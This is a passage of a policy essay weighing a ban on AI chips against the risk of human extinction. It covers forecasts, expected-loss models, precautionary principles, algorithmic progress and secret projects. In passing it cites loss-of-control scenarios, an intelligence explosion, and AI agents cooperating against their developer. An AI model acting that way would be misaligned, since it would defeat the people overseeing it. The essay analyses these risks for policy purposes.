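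The paper says very little about extinction. It names "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" as the most extreme outcome that might follow a loss of control, cites earlier work, and gives no probability. It makes one step toward that outcome more plausible, since a sudden acceleration would leave people less time to notice and correct a problem. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. It recommends compulsory reporting, independent audits and ways to slow automated research, and does not call for a ban on chips.

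### What experts think the probability is

The most careful attempt to estimate the chance of extinction is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or above and a quarter at 0.25 per cent or below. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent, and their upper quartile was only 1 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organisers paid them for succeeding, but few people changed their minds.

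A larger survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), produced higher numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent. Some of the questions included permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

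Both surveys predate the evidence from 2026, and more recent estimates come mostly from individuals. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. The Los Angeles Times reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus included a warning about "existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of what the company believes, because companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. But many academics with no company to promote share the concern, so a commercial motive can explain only part of it.

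### The objection to using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, argue that such figures should not guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. But extinction through AI has no close precedent, and no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork even when it is expressed as a number.

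A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would greatly exaggerate very unlikely dangers, yet an evaluator using a common scoring method would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. The same method penalises anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that later happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

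They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

Their wider view is that AI is a "normal technology". *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern, but said that the effects of more capable AI will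 take decades because there are so many bottlenecks in the way.

This view fits hospitals and law firms, which adopt new tools slowly, better than it fits the Hugging Face incident. That incident did not depend on any business adopting the model responsible, which OpenAI was using internally and did not plan to release. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI takes over, because it is digital and the companies control it. The bottlenecks would matter more for the later steps towards extinction. An AI would still need materials and experiments to build weapons or factories, and Chan and colleagues accept that these needs might hold back even a superhuman system.

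### Replies, and the charge of a double standard

A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay points out that we can't be confident the risk is small if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This prediction is about an event without precedent, so it needs the same kind of support that they demand from others. They promised to argue for it in a later essay.

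The evidence has also changed since they wrote. They suspected that little could change a forecaster's mind about extinction, but they were happy for people to forecast intermediate milestones. The length of tasks and the behaviour of agents are roughly milestones of that sort. Someone who doubted in 2024 that AI agents would cooperate against their developer now has a reason to reconsider, even if nobody can turn that into a percentage.

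Their advice to choose policies that help at any level of risk is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report incidents. It doesn't help a government decide on a measure that would be useful only if the risk were substantial, such as a chip ban. To reject a ban, a government has to judge that the risk is too low or that the ban wouldn't work, so it needs at least a rough estimate of the probability. How much a small probability should count is a separate question.

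Alexander accuses critics of Plan A of a double standard. Many of them objected that tracking AI chips would create a worldwide surveillance state. By his account, they won't accept even a minimal danger from the plan because its benefits are merely "speculative". The surveillance state is also speculative, since nobody has tried the plan or measured the chance that it would lead to tyranny, and experts disagree about it. He thinks they take this unproven danger seriously while treating the danger the plan is meant to prevent as zero.

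He also thinks the feared consequences are less likely than critics suppose. Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, much as American law does for makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax. He says the January 2026 export rules already impose several similar requirements, and that the people who later denounced the plan hardly noticed them. He concedes that drug laws have led to police raids and searches, so there is some precedent for fearing indirect effects.

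The charge is fair against anyone who demands proof of AI's dangers but not of regulation's. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument, which places the burden on whoever wants to restrict others. It also supports Plan A more than a full ban, because Alexander is defending registration and inspection, which he guesses would directly add a few per cent to the price of AI chips. If governments removed existing chips, as Krueger proposes, a hospital that rents AI services would be certain to lose them on the day the data centre closed.

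## The argument that a small chance of catastrophe is enough

A hospital's certain loss of its AI services could still be a price worth paying if it made a much larger loss less likely. Homeowners reason this way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. Advocates of a chip ban apply the same reasoning to human extinction, in roughly four steps:

1. An AI catastrophe would cost everyone the rest of their lives, and nobody could reverse it.
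2. A ban on AI chips would make the catastrophe less likely.
3. The ban would also cost people something, but only a limited amount.
4. A government can therefore be right to ban the chips even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

Few people dispute that extinction would be a vast and permanent loss. Most of the disagreement is about whether a ban would work and how much harm it would do. The four steps also leave out a danger raised in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* by the blogger thedavidsj, who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. Whoever controlled the world's compute, he argues, would have great power and might use it to set up a permanent dictatorship. He writes that people often present the choice as one between a large risk of catastrophe and a "cosmically irrelevant delay" in enjoying AI's benefits,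 which ignores this danger. The argument therefore also has to assume that the ban creates no comparable danger.

### Unequal errors

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a version of the argument that doesn't require estimating a probability. On their book's website, under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they defend their limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. They don't think it's worth finding out exactly how large a data centre can safely be, because a limit that is too low delays a few projects, while one that is too high means everyone dies. They add that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few private owners would reach the limit.

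An engineer who is unsure how much weight an old bridge can bear posts a low limit, because a detour does a lorry driver far less harm than a collapse. The same reasoning is a good way to choose between a limit of eight chips and one of 16, since hardly anyone would notice the difference. It is less helpful for deciding how low the limit should go, because it also favours four chips over eight and none over four unless somebody counts the harm each further cut would do. A limit of eight would mainly affect wealthy hobbyists, but a limit of zero would harm hospitals and their patients.

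Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the safe limit to fall over time. Even if governments banned new models, people could study the existing ones and learn how to build AI with less computing power. A limit that was low enough when legislators chose it could then become too high, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research as well.

### The break-even probability

Comparing the two errors requires five quantities. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a ban and *r* the share of that probability the ban would remove. Let *L* be what people would lose in a catastrophe, *C* what they would lose because of the ban, and *q* the probability that the ban itself would cause a catastrophe of similar size.

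Without a ban, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, people pay *C* for certain. They also still face whatever part of the original risk the ban fails to remove, plus the risk it adds. The ban is the better choice if

*p* × *L* > *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *q* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* > *C*/*L* + *q*

The left side is how much the ban lowers the probability of catastrophe. The right side is the ban's cost as a fraction of what is at stake, plus the risk the ban adds. Dividing the right side by *r* gives the break-even probability, above which the ban is worthwhile.

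The inputs in this table are invented to show how the condition behaves. Losses are in years of life per person.

| Invented case | *L* | *C* | *r* | *q* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ban | 40 | 0.1 | 25% | 0 | 1% |
| Cheap ban that adds a small risk of its own | 40 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Ban that also slows medicine, at a cost of two further years | 40 | 2.1 | 25% | 0 | 21% |

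The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. A ban that takes 0.1 years from each person takes about five weeks of life, or anything else they would value as highly. Five weeks is 0.25 per cent of 40 years, so to be worthwhile this ban has to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percentage points. Since it removes only a quarter of the risk, the risk has to be at least 1 per cent to begin with.

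The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who put extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, would support the ban that harms medicine least, be undecided about the second ban and reject the third. The median superforecaster, at 0.38 per cent, would reject all three. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ban if they differ on how much it would harm medicine.

The ban's effectiveness matters just as much. If the low-harm ban removed only 5 per cent of the risk, its break-even probability would rise from 1 to 5 per cent. Because no probability can exceed 100 per cent, a ban that removes a quarter of the risk can never be worth more than a quarter of *L*, or ten years of life per person. For the third step to hold, the ban's harm must be below that ceiling, not just limited.

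The condition also treats any catastrophe the ban causes as being as bad as extinction. thedavidsj thinks a permanent dictatorship could be worse than no future, because it might involve vast suffering. Anyone who agrees should give *q* extra weight, while someone who thinks most people under a dictatorship would still have lives worth living should give it less.

### Whether the cost is small

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the danger, now argues that giving up superintelligence could deprive people alive today of far more than a few years of life each. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom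 thinks superintelligence could develop treatments that prevent most of those deaths.

His simplest model counts only people who are already alive. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

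(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. In the terms used above, *L* has grown to 1,400 years, because a catastrophe would also destroy the long lives people might have had. A permanent and completely effective ban would cost them 1,360 of those years.

The result depends heavily on the medical gain. The cut-off would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and about 5 per cent if it added two. The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it also leaves out a temporary ban. When Bostrom assumes that researchers can make AI safer during a delay, the best delay is typically a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and allowing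 for this caution makes the best delays longer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter complained that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse considering only existing people as an overall view, but that it might be part of a better one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

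### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied a similar trade-off with income included. In the first model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* each year and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in that year. Let *v* be the value people place on a year of life, as a multiple of what they consume in a year. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

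*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual official methods and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should continue. As people grow richer, they value their lives more highly, and once *v* reaches 10, society should stop.

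How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should stop at once in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the model.

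In his second model, society faces the whole risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. If it declines, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year as usual. These are the highest risks of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate | AI gives everyone unlimited consumption, but no longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
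| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Halving the death rate, by contrast, doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and people who are already comfortable still want the extra century. So the case for accepting the risk depends much more on medicine than on income.

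Jones doesn't model a chip ban, but his cut-offs are the break-even probabilities for a ban that permanently removes both the risk and the benefits of AI. At *γ* = 2, such a ban would be justified above a risk of 4.9 per cent if AI brought only faster growth, and above 29 per cent if it also halved the death rate. If the ban removed all the benefits but only a quarter of the risk, these thresholds would rise to about 17 and 62 per cent. Such a weak ban would presumably preserve some of the benefits too, so these higher figures are upper limits. The break-even condition above would be stricter than Jones's because it treats the loss from a ban as certain, whereas in his model people lose AI's benefits only if they would have survived to enjoy them.

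The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, as Jones acknowledges. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the cut-offs. Tom Houlden's essay, also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the work by allowing for pauses to work on safety and for economic growth from sources other than AI. It shows that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

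In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The paper begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

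His baseline case has a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only people now alive, he finds that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran ten million simulations with different values. The average was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

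These percentages are probably too high. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years would cost each American around $134,000. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. Jones's simpler point still holds, because a measure that removed the whole 1 per cent risk for less than $100,000 per person would be worth buying.

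He told Gilson (2026) that nobody has to believe the probability of catastrophe is 90 per cent before acting, because even 1 per cent would justify economically large measures. He has safety research in mind, perhaps paid for by a tax on GPUs. A government can adjust a research budget from year to year while people keep using AI, whereas a ban takes away the benefits along with the danger.

### Counting future generations

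An *L* of 40 years counts only the people alive today, but extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. Jones makes a modest allowance for this by adding one future generation, as large as the present population, whose members each have twice as many years ahead of them as the average person now. This triples the years of life at stake and raises the best level of spending in his baseline case from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

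In the invented examples, the same allowance raises *L* from 40 years to 120. The break-even probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.33 per cent for the ban that does little harm, and from 21 per cent to 7 per cent for the ban that slows medicine. For the ban that adds a 0.5 per cent risk of its own, it falls only from 3 per cent to 2.3 per cent, because a catastrophe caused by the ban would harm future people too. That ban's break-even probability can't fall below *q* divided by *r*, or 2 per cent, however many generations *L* includes.

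These figures assume that the ban does not harm future people, which may be almost true if it is temporary. A ten-year delay in a cancer treatment harms patients who die in those ten years, but people born a century later still get the treatment. A permanent ban would deprive every later generation of the treatment, so *C* would grow along with *L*.

Jones's first paper illustrates the difference with the case of unlimited consumption. At *γ* = 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings no medical benefit. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. Concern for future generations can therefore support a temporary ban but count heavily against a permanent one.

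### When the probability is too small to use

If *L* includes every person who might ever live, the ban's harm becomes negligible by comparison, and even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to justify any sacrifice. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward, however unlikely, outweighs any finite sacrifice.

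*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names two flaws in Pascal's argument. Many religions promise an infinite reward, so the wager doesn't show which one to choose. People are also bad at reasoning about minute probabilities. They can handle one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but they mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. The essay's guess for the chance of extinction through AI is perhaps 1 per cent. It points out that this is roughly the chance that someone has coeliac disease, which nobody considers too small to think about.

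The probability that matters for a ban is *p* × *r*, the chance that the ban prevents extinction. For the cheap ban at its break-even point, this is one in 400, which is still an ordinary probability. But a high risk of extinction doesn't guarantee a high chance of preventing it. If extinction were 10 per cent likely and a ban removed only a millionth of that risk, the ban would have a one-in-ten-million chance of saving anyone, and the comparison with Pascal would be fair.

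A reader's comment beneath the essay says that critics usually mean a different small probability, the chance that the future will contain astronomical numbers of people. A higher chance of extinction makes that future less likely. Their objection is therefore a good reply to a case for a ban that depends on those future people, but it has little force against one based on the 40 years that the average living person stands to lose.

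Pascal's problem of rival religions also has a counterpart here. As *L* grows without limit, *C*/*L* approaches zero and the condition becomes *p* × *r* > *q*. The decision then depends only on which of two uncertain probabilities is larger, and the burden on living people makes no difference. An opponent who sees a one-in-a-billion chance that a ban leads to permanent dictatorship could use the same reasoning to reject the ban if its chance of preventing extinction is even slightly lower.

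In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not be guided by appeals to the distant future, because these imply that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A chip ban would also have to pass a cost-benefit analysis, one that counts everything people alive today would lose from it.

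### Precautionary principles

People who distrust all these probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, might prefer a rule that doesn't need them. One such rule is the precautionary principle in environmental law, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares a weak version with a stronger one. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version comes from scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998. They said that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should have to prove it safe.

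Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, governments shouldn't ignore AI risk merely because it is speculative. But this version supports only cost-effective measures, so a government would still have to compare a ban's costs with its benefits. The strong version appears to go further and put the burden of proof on AI developers and chipmakers.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong version gives no guidance. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. In an earlier article published by the Cato Institute, *Paralyzing Principle*, he notes that the strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible harm. Applied to AI chips, it would forbid making them, because someone might use them to build a dangerous system.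 It would also forbid banning them, because patients might die waiting for treatments and officials might abuse their power.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they are more troubled by losing a treatment than by never getting it. They also tend to focus on a terrible outcome without considering how likely it is. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and gives spending against terrorism as an example, but he objects to counting the risks on only one side.

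Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle neither requires eliminating all risk nor ignores trade-offs. By shifting the burden of proof, it makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. This is a fair defence of safety reviews for new AI models, which a developer can test before release. It is less convincing for chips, because a manufacturer can't show in advance that no buyer will misuse one.

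Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into more exact rules. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is far too cautious, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only if four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- people care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
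- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- the feared outcomes are realistic.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and its probability is very hard to estimate. Experts disagree about whether it is realistic. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, since someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about a possible cure. A chip ban also wouldn't guarantee any minimum. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, everyone might still die, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without a ban. Strictly applied, maximin counts slightly against the ban, because it would have made people worse off before they died.

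Another rule, minimax regret, does better here. A government following it compares each choice with the one that would have turned out best, and picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the cheap-ban example, the regret is 0.1 years of life per person if the government bans chips needlessly, and 39.9 years if it fails to impose a ban that would have worked. The rule therefore favours the ban without anyone having to estimate *p*. But this holds only if the ban can't itself cause a catastrophe. If it can, the regret from banning might also be about 40 years per person, and the rule no longer gives the government a clear reason to act.

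## Whether a chip ban would reduce the danger

The break-even examples assumed that a ban would remove 5 or 25 per cent of the danger. Those figures were invented, and nobody has measured the real one. It could be high if AI can't improve much without more chips, or close to zero if developers can get the same results by improving their software, hiding hardware or working in a country outside the ban. A ban might also postpone the danger without reducing it.

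### How fewer chips would slow AI

A shortage of chips limits the size of training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and 1,000 need almost eight years. A shortage also limits experiments, because researchers test ideas on smaller models before a large run. AI systems that do research, as they increasingly do at Anthropic, also need chips to run.

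AI has improved through both more compute and better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) notes that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three a year. Together, these are equivalent to increasing compute about twelvefold a year, or a hundredfold in about 22 months. If a ban held compute constant and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the hundredfold gain would take a little over four years, so progress would continue but less than half as fast.

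### Better algorithms on the same chips

Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms vary. An influential study by Ho and colleagues found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Whitfill has argued that this total may be ten times too high, which would make the yearly gain 2 times. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about 4 times a year.

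If training became a hundred times more efficient, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would fit within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, unless the coalition had lowered the limit by then.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times at most | Experiments with small models | 11 years or more |
| 2 times | Historical estimate, corrected downwards | 6 to 7 years |
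| 2.5 to 3 times | Historical estimates | 4 to 5 years |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | Just over 3 years |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models with and without improvements from the period, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimate that the total gain for small models, including from improvements they didn't test, is less than a hundredfold.

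Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, and the gap should widen in larger models. If so, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from buying more chips, and a ban would slow that progress too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale but acknowledges that this may be wrong.

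This is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so applying the results to leading models is extrapolation. A ban on new chips would also leave developers with the enormous number they already have, so they would keep every large-scale gain made so far and miss only those that need still more compute.

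Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also expect limits on hardware to slow progress without stopping it. In their tests on small models of two sizes, methods that work at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient, while methods designed for large models made the small ones worse.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asked whether researchers could still have discovered the improvements under a limit on chips. He listed 36 improvements that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for private owners. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

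Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed. But researchers short of chips would presumably learn to use them more carefully. The compute needed to develop an improvement is also rising, and if the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. A strict limit would therefore slow research more in future than in the past. Barnett still concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves, which helps to explain why his colleagues want to ban some research as well.

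Some researchers fear that someone will discover an algorithm that makes the number of chips almost irrelevant. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of one H100 chip, so a sufficiently good algorithm might need very little hardware. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, and people have tried to imitate the brain for decades without finding such an algorithm. But if someone did find one, a chip ban would offer hardly any protection.

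The same uncertainty applies to the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe. An explosion is more likely if AI can keep improving its own software on a fixed number of chips, but a ban on new chips would then do little to prevent it. If research needs ever more chips, the ban would work much better, but an explosion would be less likely even without a ban.

### Chips already in use

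A ban on production would leave a very large stock of existing chips in place. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. One per cent of that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 13 days, if its owner could connect the chips. Developers who couldn't buy new chips could also switch some of their existing ones from serving customers to training.

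Wear alone would not make the existing stock of chips less dangerous, so a government would have to monitor or remove them. A commenter beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the chips fail each year and algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the surviving chips could do 20 per cent more work than the whole stock did the year before. If algorithms improve by a factor of three, they could do 140 per cent more.

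Most existing AI chips should be easy to find. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports the plan's estimate that the United States and China would trace 98.5 per cent of them, because most sit in huge data centres and the sellers have records of the rest. Rodriguez and Cox similarly write in a summary that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Neither figure comes from a search. The untraced 1.5 per cent would also be a lot of hardware, equal to about 330,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

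### Secret projects

Plan A assumes that a secret project would have roughly 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the project could make up that difference in about three years. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, it would need more than eight years.

A secret project would probably be slower than this, because it could run fewer experiments and would have trouble recruiting. The authors think it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. They see about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project builds AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. They say members of their team had different intuitions about this.

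How much a chip ban would reduce the danger depends heavily on what the secret project can learn from everyone else. If legal laboratories have a fixed number of chips, they have to improve their software instead, and software is easy to steal or copy. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calls this a major drawback of banning new chips and factories. It suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips.

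A ban could also make hidden chips more valuable. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan asked why governments shouldn't dismantle the whole supply chain, the reply was that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might gain a decisive one in a world that had given up advanced chips. In that world, the project might be a few years from automating AI research by 2040, while diplomats were still negotiating how to restart legally.

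The commenter was less worried. A secret project couldn't replace its broken chips, and in a world without advanced computers and robots it would have to build factories and armies that spies could see. He thought espionage would expose it more than 70 per cent of the time. He also doubted that the United States or China would start a secret project if both were frightened enough of AI to destroy their own chip factories. This is plausible while they remain frightened, but later leaders may see the danger differently.

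### Countries that do not join

Critics often object that a ban would only give the lead to whichever country refuses to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose members drafted the treaty, replies that a coalition doesn't need every country if it controls chips, factories and access to cloud computing. Without TSMC's plants and ASML's machines, a country outside the coalition couldn't easily build its own chips. It also couldn't buy new chips or rent the coalition's, and its existing chips would wear out.

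The draft would also forbid citizens of member states from funding, teaching or helping with banned research anywhere in the world. If a country came close to superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose sanctions, attack its computers or destroy its hardware, which has its own dangers.

This is a good answer for a country with few chips and no advanced factories, but a poor one for China or the United States. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail because the second-placed country would catch up, and that every country with a very large number of chips has to join. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An American ban would therefore affect most of the world's chips, but the remaining quarter would still be equivalent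 to more than five million H100s, and foreign factories could keep adding to it.

Even a complete coalition might lose its advantage eventually. Researchers could move abroad, and MIRI's team concedes that a country with few chips could erode the coalition's lead through better algorithms, though it expects this to take many years. By the rough estimates in the table above, a country with a hundredth of the compute would need 11 years to do what the coalition could do when the ban began if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, and about four years if they became 3 times as efficient.

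### Catching up after a ban

Even a ban that works may not last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation over Ukraine. Plan A puts the chance that its own deal collapses or badly weakens by 2040 at about 50 per cent.

The danger of a collapse would depend on what governments had allowed before it. Plan A limits what AI can do but lets companies keep adding chips. Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that the world would have 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. The danger could then be greater than if nobody had slowed AI down.

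A ban on new chips and factories avoids most of this, which is a strong argument for limiting hardware directly. But ideas for better algorithms would still accumulate during the ban. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for ten years, each chip could then do the work of about 58 chips today, or about 59,000 if the yearly factor were three. Companies would also rush to buy hardware when the ban ended, and if governments had closed only the production lines for AI chips, TSMC could restart them fairly soon.

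Krueger's broader ban would leave more time. The commenter who favoured dismantling the supply chain guessed that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train leading models again if governments also destroyed the equipment that makes chipmaking tools and dispersed the engineers. Diplomats could use those years to restore the agreement. That guess, however, applies to a much more destructive ban than one that shuts the factories and leaves the machines inside.

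### What export controls on China achieved

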